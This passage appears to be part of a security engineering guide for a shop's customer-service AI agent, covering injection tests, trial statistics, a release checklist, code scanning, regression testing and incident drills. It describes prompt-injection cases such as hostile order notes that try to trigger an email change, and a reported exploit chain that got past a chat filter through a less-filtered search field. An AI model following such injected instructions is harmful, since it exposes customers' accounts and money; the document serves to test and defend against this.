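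### Testing without the model

*From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a talk by two NVIDIA security specialists, advises developers to assume that prompt injection will succeed and to look for the remaining risk in the tools. A test can apply this advice by replacing the model with a script. In a copy of the shop with invented customers, the script uses Ana's credential to call get_order with Ben's order number. It then adds a customer_id argument, which the tool should reject, and repeats the call with an expired credential and an altered one. The results stay valid when the shop changes its model.

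*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) notes that a deterministic guardrail blocks the same payload on every retry. One run per case is therefore usually enough, and testers should use the time to try more cases. Faults that depend on timing need repeated runs, because two servers may approve turns on the same credits only once in thousands of simultaneous requests.

A service that refuses everything would pass all these tests, so the script must also ask for Ana's own order and receive it. The tester should then remove the customer filter from the test copy and confirm that the test fails. Arceo and Narsing made a similar comparison in their document search trials. Nearly every probe caused a leak without the permission check and none did with it, so the absence of leaks was not just due to weak probes. They also varied whether the agent's loop ran on the server or in the client's software. A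 customer who controls the client can skip any check inside it, so the script should call each of the shop's services directly as well as through the chat page.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the real model reads 300 hostile order notes and never calls change_email. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

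(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. So 300 clean trials still allow a failure rate of 1%. If 36 of the shop's daily tool results contain an injection, as assumed earlier, a 1% rate would mean a successful attack about every three days. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials. At 6.3 cents for a typical turn, 300 trials cost about $19 and 3,000 about $189, so cost is a poor excuse for a small test.

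A single failure in 300 trials raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. A clean rerun doesn't show that the failure was a fluke, because an agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing each batch of 300. A team that runs ten batches without changing anything has a 40% chance of getting at least one with no failures.

The bound also requires independent trials. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that near-duplicate attacks and varied ones produce different cumulative success rates, and recommends fixing the number of attempts before the test. If the tester runs 30 notes ten times each, and the outcome depends mostly on the note's wording, the test has closer to 30 independent trials than 300, so the bound is about 10%.

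Repeating each note is still useful, because a model may resist an attack once and obey it later. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with identical wording. By the author's informal reading, the model complied at least once with about 42% of them. Three automatic scoring methods put the figure at 50%, 80% and 100%, so the choice of scoring method mattered as much as the repetition. The shop can avoid this scoring problem in most tests by checking its tool gateway's log to see whether change_email ran.

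*DUMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agent security, measures reliability over repeated trials as well as the attack success rate. If c of n trials succeed, it estimates the chance that k trials would all succeed as C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C counts the ways to choose k trials. If a trial counts as a success when the agent resists an attack, an agent that resists in nine of ten trials has an estimated 84/120, or 70%, chance of resisting three times in a row. When an attacker can keep trying, this figure describes the agent's security better than the 90% rate for a single trial.

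### A release checklist

The shop should not release the agent until it passes every row.

| Control | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Tool calls with a missing, expired or altered credential | The service refuses them all and accepts a valid one |
| Tool permissions | get_order with Ana's credential and Ben's order number | The same "no order found" reply as for a number that doesn't exist |
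| Refund rules | A second refund for one item; refunds beyond the daily ceiling | No second payment; refunds beyond the ceiling wait for an employee |
| Fresh authentication | change_email with no code, a used code and a sixth guess | The address stays the same |
| Injection classifier | Known attacks mixed with ordinary messages | Detection and false alarm rates no worse than in the last release |
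| Egress control | A scripted reply with an outside link and image | The browser receives neither |
| Tool list | An order note with an instruction to change the email address | No form opens and the address stays the same in 300 trials |
| Session isolation | A marker in Ana's data, then a session as Ben | The marker never appears in Ben's context or replies |
| Retries and circuit breaker | A payment service that always times out | Three requests per refund, all with one key; the breaker opens after five failures |
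| Rate and spending limits | A burst from 1,000 new accounts | Their pool stops at $1,500, and a customer with a delivered order still gets an answer |
| Audit log | An edited refund record, with all later fingerprints recomputed | The check finds a mismatch with the outside checkpoint |

The order note needs two tests because a model writes the tool list and code enforces it. In the first, a script calls change_email when the list contains only the two read-only tools, and the program must refuse the call. In the second, the real models handle 300 differently worded notes, including some that the tester has revised after seeing how the defences respond, as an adaptive attacker would. The tester should record attempted calls as well as completed ones. If attempts rise from 2% to 20% after an update, the shop is relying much more heavily on the tool list, even if the list blocked every attempt.

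To simulate a failing tool, the tester replaces the payment service with a stand-in. One version never responds. Another makes the payment but doesn't deliver its reply, and the test passes only if the stand-in has recorded exactly one payment after all the retries.

The burst can reveal a conflict between the per-account limit on simultaneous turns and the spending circuit breaker, even if each works alone. If each account can run two turns at a time, 1,000 accounts can start 2,000 turns within seconds, at a cost of about $126. That trips the breaker, which opens at $50 a minute, and stops the agent for everyone, even though the separate spending pools were meant to prevent this. Each pool therefore needs its own breaker and its own share of the turns in progress. The shop can run this test without paying for it by using the stand-in model from the session tests with fixed token counts added.

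### Leaks that benchmarks miss

Published benchmarks can't replace the session isolation test. A benchmark such as AgentDojo scores one task at a time, and Siu and colleagues point out that benchmarks typically reset the agent's context between tasks, so they miss leaks between sessions. In their example, an agent sees an administrator's credential while debugging on Monday and reuses it for an unrelated task on Friday. A benchmark that resets the context between the two tasks would pass the agent on both. Siu and colleagues add that benchmarks don't specify who may see what, so even one that kept the context couldn't recognise a leak.

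*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can find only the secrets they are allowed to see. In each of four groups of six agents, one agent saves two secrets, one for its group and one for itself, each with a unique marker. All 24 agents then search for all eight secrets, using each secret's own wording as the query. Of these 192 searches, 28 should succeed and 164 should find nothing, and software checks every result against that expectation. The test waits between saving and searching because the service processes new records in the background, and a search that ran too early would find nothing and look like a pass.

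The shop can do the same with a few dozen test customers and its own storage. The server has to keep running between Ana's session and Ben's, because a restart would clear the shared variables and caches being tested.

### Scanning the code

Some faults are visible in the code before anyone runs it. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, March 2026) describes an open-source scanner for Python agents. The scanner traces data within each function to see whether outside input can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command, and treats such a path as more serious in a tool the model can call. It also looks for credentials left in files and overly broad permissions in MCP settings.

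The researchers tested the scanner on 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40 and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners raised no false alarms, but Semgrep found only 10 of the vulnerabilities and Bandit 11. The gap would probably be smaller on other code, because the researchers built the benchmark themselves and ten of the vulnerabilities were in MCP settings, which general-purpose scanners don't examine. Still, the scanner reads 22,000 lines in under a second, so the shop can run it on every change and block a release when it finds a serious fault.

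Agent Audit doesn't follow data between functions or try any injections. It would also probably miss the shop's most dangerous mistake, a query without the customer filter, because such a query is valid code with no unsafe input, and only someone who knows the shop's rules can recognise the fault. The shop can add a small check that rejects any tool that takes a customer number as an argument.

### Testing every way in

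A control may also guard only some of the ways to reach the agent. In July 2026, Rein Security reported a five-stage chain of flaws in an unnamed major retailer's shopping assistant. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, the assistant could fetch content from outside websites to compare products. Rein says the assistant's main chat had stronger filtering than the app's ordinary search field, and that its researchers used the search field to get past the filter. They say they then learned about the assistant's instructions and tools and eventually ran code on its backend, all without special access.

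Outsiders can't check this account while the retailer remains anonymous, and Rein Security has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies need to monitor what agents do after a prompt gets through. But unequal filters across channels are a plausible and ordinary mistake. The shop should run its checklist through the chat page, app, search field, email and phone, and compare the results.

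The company says it found the flaws on 12 March and told the retailer the next day, and that the retailer had not fixed them by 16 July. A test only helps if someone is responsible for acting on the results, so the shop should name that person for each row of the checklist before release.

### What to test again after a change

A passed checklist applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating every model update as a security event if the application has tools or private data.

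| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, or the developer's instructions | Everything that uses the real model, and the number of steps in ordinary turns |
| New tool, or a new argument or returned field | Direct calls with another customer's data, the order note trials and the log check |
| Help pages or document index | Permission probes, and a search for planted instructions |
| Database, cache or server settings | Session isolation, simultaneous requests and the log check |

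Adding a tool requires repeating the trials with the real model, because the tool's description enters every context and may change how the agent uses the other tools.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of tests that covers the main tasks and every failure seen before. The tests check for broken rules, such as a weakened refusal, and don't require identical text. The shop should report the results for each risk separately. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise a model's average accuracy and still make it fail cases that the old version passed. No single measure reliably predicted which cases would fail, so the shop has to run them all.

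*RADE* (2026) offers a simple way to find changes that deserve attention. It records the type of outcome for each request, such as an answer, a refusal or a handover to a person, and calculates

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

the share of requests x for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes. If 40 of 1,000 test requests change, D is 4%, and an employee can read all 40. Some may be improvements. The shop should also run the old version twice, because if it disagrees with itself on 30 requests, chance explains most of the difference. D won't reveal an answer that changes from right to wrong, so those need a separate check.

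Models sometimes change without announcement. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite Anthropic's account of bugs in August 2025 that misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests while the interface stayed the same. In their small trial, code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. They suspect a silent change, though with three to five runs per prompt it may have been chance. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises pinning the model version where the provider allows it and keeping a few test cases that reveal changes in behaviour. Running fifty such cases every night would cost the shop about $3.

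### Releasing in stages and paying outsiders

Even a good checklist misses things real customers do. The shop can first run the new version on copies of live conversations with its write tools disconnected, then release it to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone. Each customer should stay on one version throughout a session. The shop should decide beforehand which results would make it return everyone to the old version.

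A small rollout stage catches only common faults. At 1% of traffic, the new version handles 200 conversations a day. After three days without a serious fault, the 3/n bound on the fault rate is 0.5%, which still allows up to 100 faulty conversations a day at full traffic. On the earlier assumption, an injection also reaches the new version only about once every three days at this stage, so the stage can't replace the trials with hostile notes.

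A bug bounty rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, and they try things the shop's testers didn't think of. As a guide to price, Microsoft paid $8,000 for the Copilot Studio injection and OpenAI paid $5,000 for the shared chat flaw. The shop should give each researcher two test accounts and pay for results such as reading the other account's order, but not for making the agent say something odd. It should also ask how many attempts an attack took, and repeat it at least that many times before deciding that it doesn't work.

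### Practising for an incident

Lynch and Harang also tell developers to plan for response and recovery. The shop most needs to be able to switch off one tool quickly, because an employee who can only close the entire service will hesitate to do it. A drill for issue_refund could run as follows:

1. Without warning, the person running the drill tells the employee on duty that the agent is paying false refund claims.
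2. The employee switches off issue_refund at the tool gateway, not through an instruction to the model.
3. Test customers try to get refunds through a new turn, a turn already in progress, a confirmation button that was on the screen before the switch, and the queue of delayed refunds. All four must fail to pay.
4. Other test customers look up and cancel orders, which must still work. Customers who want refunds see a link to the ordinary form.
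5. The employee switches the tool back on, and the queue pays each legitimate refund once.

The main result of a drill is the time between the warning and the last refund. At two or three refunds a minute, about 25 more go through if an employee needs ten minutes to find the switch that stops them. The shop should hold one drill at night, when the engineer who built the switch is asleep.

Another drill can test whether an employee can find the victims of an attack. The person running it puts a harmless marker in a test product's title, has a known set of test customers ask about the product, and asks the employee to list every affected session from the audit log. The employee passes by producing the complete list within an hour.

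## Why the controls can take more work than the agent

An agent's central loop can be short, but controls such as a drill in the middle of the night take a lot of effort. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, draws on interviews with 20 teams that had agents in production or pilot use, and some of those teams said the loop was straightforward to write. Whether the controls take more work than the agent depends mostly on what the agent is allowed to do and what the company already has in place.

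### An inventory for the shop

The first row of the table covers a basic agent that works in a demonstration. The other rows list what each control adds.

| Part | New code | Stored data | Tests | Who else must agree | Continuing duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | Loop, instructions, five tools, chat page | Conversations | Sample questions | Customer service | Correcting poor answers |
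| Identity | Credential exchange, confirmation form | Pending changes, codes | Expired and altered credentials | Login team | Replacing signing keys |
| Tool permissions | Customer filter, refund rules, staff approval page | Refund totals | Requests for a stranger's order | Database owners, finance | Reviewing each new tool |
| Filtering | Text clean-up, classifier, link templates | Flags, allowed domains | Known attacks, outside links | Web team | Reading flags, tracking domain expiry |
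| Checks on tool calls | Tool list, confirmation buttons | Confirmed actions | Hostile order notes | Chat page designers | Watching for needless refusals |
| Session isolation | Cache keys, sign-out handling | Separate records for each customer | Markers in two accounts | Server team | Checking each new cache |
| Limits on runaway work | Step limits, circuit breakers, idempotency keys | Unfinished actions | A failing payment service | Payments team | Completing stuck refunds |
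| Rate and spending limits | Token buckets, spending pools | Balances | A burst from new accounts | Finance | Raising caps before a sale |
| Audit log | Tool gateway, hash chain, alerts | Log, keys, outside checkpoints | An edited record | Data protection officer | Answering alerts and erasure requests |
| Testing | Scripted model, copy of the shop | Test customers | Filters removed on purpose | Owner of each control | Repeating tests, holding drills |

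Nine of the ten rows are controls, but the amount of work per row varies greatly. A token bucket is a few lines of arithmetic, while the customer filter may mean changing a database that several teams depend on. What counts as a control is also partly a matter of classification. Any refund page needs protection against paying twice, with or without a language model, so a manager could count the idempotency keys as part of either the controls or the agent.

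Estimates can easily leave out the time other teams need to approve the work. *Production is the New Prototype*, 8th Light's conference notes, describes how approval used to work at the financial company Chime. The legal team explained the rules at the start of a project and approved or blocked the result at the end. If they blocked it, the developers had to start again. Now compliance staff help write the tests, and developers learn of problems within hours. The shop could do the same by having finance write the refund tests.

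### Why the work grows

Suppose the shop wants a sixth tool, change_delivery_address. The function only replaces one field in an order. Before release, the developers also have to apply the customer filter, refuse the change once the parcel has left, add the tool to the tool list, build a confirmation from the shop's own records, limit how often a customer can use it, and log every call. They then test it in every channel and repeat the trials with the real model.

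Each added tool or table creates more places where someone can forget the filter, and the agent can also make its calls in different orders. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that access control is hard for agents because they choose their own path through a task while permissions and conditions may change. Five tools allow 5³ = 125 sequences of three calls, and a sixth tool raises the number to 216. Nobody can review every sequence, so the shop checks each call separately, which requires a set of rules for each tool.

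Old internal systems add work because their developers assumed every caller was trustworthy. The shop's order service may accept any customer number because the website has always checked it first. The order team has to make the service check credentials itself without breaking the warehouse software and accounting reports that also use it. In five of the 20 cases Pan and colleagues studied, integration with older systems and their security and compliance requirements limited what the agent could do or where the team could deploy it. One team gave its agent the same access rights as its user but still had difficulty, because the agent could get around the settings when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

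A control has to work even when other parts fail or someone is attacking it, whereas a demonstration has to work only once, under good conditions. When the model calls issue_refund, Ana's confirmation may be valid, used or expired. The log store may be up or down, and the payment service may succeed, fail or not answer. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. A demonstration shows one of them, and the developers have to decide what should happen in the other 17.

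The work also continues after release, because the team has to rerun the tests whenever the model or a tool changes. These changes can be frequent. In Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025*, a vendor's survey, 70% of regulated enterprises said they rebuilt their agent software at least every three months. Sculley, Holt and colleagues described a similar problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) and called it the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls the recurring burden of testing, monitoring, retries and guardrail upkeep a "Stochastic Tax", and argues that some of it remains however well a team builds its agent.

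### Evidence on effort

Nobody appears to have published a measured ratio of the effort to secure an agent to the effort to build it. The available evidence consists of counts of lines of code, people's reports of what they find difficult, and descriptions of individual projects.

Even before today's agents, Sculley and colleagues observed that only a tiny fraction of the code in many machine learning systems does any learning or prediction. They wrote that a mature system might end up with at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% glue code, which moves data in and out of general-purpose packages. They did not measure this split, and most glue code is not security code.

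A newer figure has the same weakness. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an analysis that classed about 1.6% of the code in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as AI decision logic and the other 98.4% as the program around it. That program includes safety controls, but also the code that runs tools and manages the context, which the agent needs to work at all.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents, nearly all of them for coding. The main parts of the smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, take up roughly 100 lines, while OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million. Their developers report benchmark results in the same range for small and large agents. Most of the additional code is for safety, user experience, extensibility and the apps through which people use the agent. Such apps and related client code make up about three fifths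 of OpenCode's code. The study shows that a finished product is far larger than its agent loop, but it doesn't measure how much of the difference is security. Lines of code are also a poor measure of effort, since one line in a shared database may need more discussion than a thousand lines of interface code.

Surveys don't clearly show that security is the biggest challenge. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% of respondents ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their biggest challenge, but only 29 people answered, and security shared a category with testing and integrating older systems. The interviewed teams prioritized the quality of the agent's work over security and often secured the agent by restricting it. Six gave it read-only access. About half of the surveyed agents served the company's own employees, so the results may understate how much security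 a public-facing agent needs.

Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI* reports newer responses, from May and June 2026. The biggest challenge was evaluation for 20% of respondents, orchestration for 18%, and security and guardrails for 15%. Among respondents who used agents, the share whose agents could write data rose from 52% to 90% in a year, so fewer teams now avoid the problem by keeping their agents read-only.

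Surveys by companies that sell agent software give conflicting results. In *State of Agent Engineering* by LangChain, which sells tools for evaluating agents, 32% of respondents named quality as a top barrier to production. In *What's holding back AI agents* by Docker, which sells tools for containing agents, 40% named security as their top blocker. DataRobot's *2026 Unmet AI Needs* comes closest to measuring time spent. In that survey, 73% thought they spent too much time on "infrastructure plumbing", but this is an opinion, and plumbing covers much more than controls.

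A few teams have published how long their projects took. The software firm madewithlove built a customer support agent in about two weeks and spent most of that time connecting outside services and coping with their limits (*Building a customer support AI agent that learns before it speaks*). In an older account, a LinkedIn team reached 80% of the quality it wanted in the first month and needed four more months to reach 95% (The Decoder's *LinkedIn shares insights into the challenges of putting LLMs to work*). The slow part of that project was improving answer quality rather than security.

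The UK government's GOV.UK Chat took much longer. It had its first prototype in July 2023 and opened to all users of the GOV.UK app almost three years later, in May 2026 (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). The article describes five areas of work. One was safety guardrails, and the other four were mainly about finding the right pages and answering well.

This evidence makes it likely that the work around the model exceeds the work on the agent loop, but it does not show that the controls alone take more work than the loop. That claim is most plausible for an agent like the shop's, which strangers can reach and which can open private records and move money.

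### When the controls take less work

An agent with only search_help would need far fewer controls than the full inventory. It would have no private records to protect and no actions to confirm, so the shop could drop the credential exchange, customer filter, refund rules and tool list. The shop would still need spending limits, separate sessions, control over links and a simple log.

Securing even such an agent can take a cautious organisation a lot of work. *GOV.UK Chat*, a record published in October 2025 by DSIT, the UK's technology department, describes an assistant that answers from public pages and takes no actions for users. Before a four-week test with at most 2,000 people, the team completed a data protection assessment, a security design review and an IT health check. The system also rejects questions that contain phone numbers, email addresses or card numbers, uses a second model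 call to check replies, and logs staff access. Later changes can mean redoing some of this work. Users liked seeing the start of an answer before the rest was ready, but the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says that showing answers this way would require redesigning some guardrails.

Being read-only is not enough by itself, because a tool like get_order still handles private records.

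A company with a well-built website already has many of the parts it needs to secure an agent. The shop has a login system, a payment service and a form for changing an email address. If the order page already sends each customer's credential to the order service, the agent can do the same, and much of the identity and permission work is finished. If the website instead relies on a service account with access to everything, the agent project has to include fixing that existing weakness.

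Coding agents have also reduced the work of writing the code. In Notion's survey, 88% of respondents agreed that they were much more productive than before. But 28% named a higher review burden as the worst effect of faster development, and 59% agreed that AI-written code would lead to major liabilities. Controls need particularly careful review, because a missing filter causes no visible error. Coding agents make the basic agent easier to build too, so the controls may still account for as large a share of the total work. Coding agents also can't decide the shop's limit for refunds issued without an employee's approval.

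### Buying a platform

A company can also buy many of the parts. Lorikeet, which sells a customer support platform, says ready-made connections to services such as Stripe and Shopify turn weeks of integration into hours of configuration. It also supplies permissions for individual actions. Arcade sells software that runs tools for multi-user agents and enforces the permissions the buyer has defined in its own systems. These claims come from the sellers, but the savings are plausible because every shop needs roughly the same connection to its payment service.

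| Part | What a platform can supply | What remains for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Login connections, credential exchange | Deciding what the agent may do for each kind of customer |
| Tool permissions | A place to enforce rules | Writing the rules, and making old services check the customer |
| Filtering | A classifier and a list of allowed domains | Choosing which fields the model reads, and keeping the list current |
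| Limits | Counters, caps and circuit breakers | Setting the thresholds and helping customers who reach them |
| Audit log | Storage and search | Matching refunds with the payment service, and answering alerts |
| Testing | Tools for running tests | Hostile cases for its own products, tests after each update, and drills |

The shop also has to check the platform's defaults, such as Copilot Studio's use of the credentials of the person who built the agent. Buying adds a supplier whose updates can change the agent's behaviour and who may handle customers' data, so the contract should require notice of updates and access to the logs.

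Whether to buy or build depends on the part. Teams often write the agent's loop themselves. Of the 20 teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues, 17 had done so, partly to avoid extra dependencies. But Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* found that the share of organisations using agent frameworks had nearly doubled in a year, to almost 18%. It also warned that frameworks can add unwelcome complexity. The shop should probably buy the login system, classifier and log storage, which work the same way everywhere, and write its own refund rules. It can then replace a supplier without working out its refund policy again.

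### An order of building for a small team

A small team that can't build the whole inventory at once can release one tool at a time. The Department for Business and Trade's *From Redbox to Assist* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the UK government, where teams start with summaries and search, keep the scope narrow, measure the results and then expand.

| Stage | Tool released | Controls that must work first |
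|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_help | Step limit, spending caps, limits per visitor, separate sessions, no links written by the model, simple log |
| 2 | get_order | Login, delegated credential, customer filter in the database, few returned fields, tests with two customers, tool gateway with a full log |
| 3 | cancel_order | Tool list, confirmation, second status check, undo period, a switch for turning off each tool |
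| 4 | issue_refund | Amount set by the server, refund caps, idempotency keys, circuit breaker, outside checkpoints, a completed drill |
| 5 | change_email | Fresh authentication outside the chat, notices to existing contacts |

Spending caps come first because even a harmless agent can run up a bill. The database filter comes before any defence against injection because it also protects against typing mistakes. The team can add an injection classifier at any stage, but no release should depend on it.

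Between stages, the team should read a sample of conversations and count how many ended with a link to an ordinary form. Stage 4 can wait if only a few customers a day ask for refunds, and the team may never need stage 5.

### When to remove a tool

The shop's website already has a secure form for changing an email address, so the agent could simply link to it. To see whether change_email is worth keeping, the shop can ask whether

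Nv > U + fL,

where N is the number of uses a year, v the saving per use compared with the form, U the yearly cost of upkeep, f the expected number of serious failures a year, and L the loss from each. Suppose customers use the tool 40 times a day and each use saves €0.50. The benefit is €7,300 a year. If a serious failure would cost €50,000, one failure every seven years would use up all but about €160 of that, which is far too little for upkeep. The failure rate is a guess, but the saving is so small that the tool would need an extremely good safety record to be worth keeping.

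The shop should also remove a tool if no employee is responsible for its tests, or if the service behind it can't check which customer is asking and nobody can change that service. Removing a tool doesn't always take the function away from customers. For example, the agent can still prepare a refund request for an employee to approve and carry out. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues used a similar split, with the agent writing bug reports and engineers making the repairs.

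To remove a tool properly, the shop must block it at the gateway and withdraw its credential. Deleting the tool's description only hides it from the model. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations should count the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as what an agent did. By that standard, a forgotten tool is a risk even if the agent has never called it, so every few months the shop should check its audit log for tools with no recent calls and switch them off.
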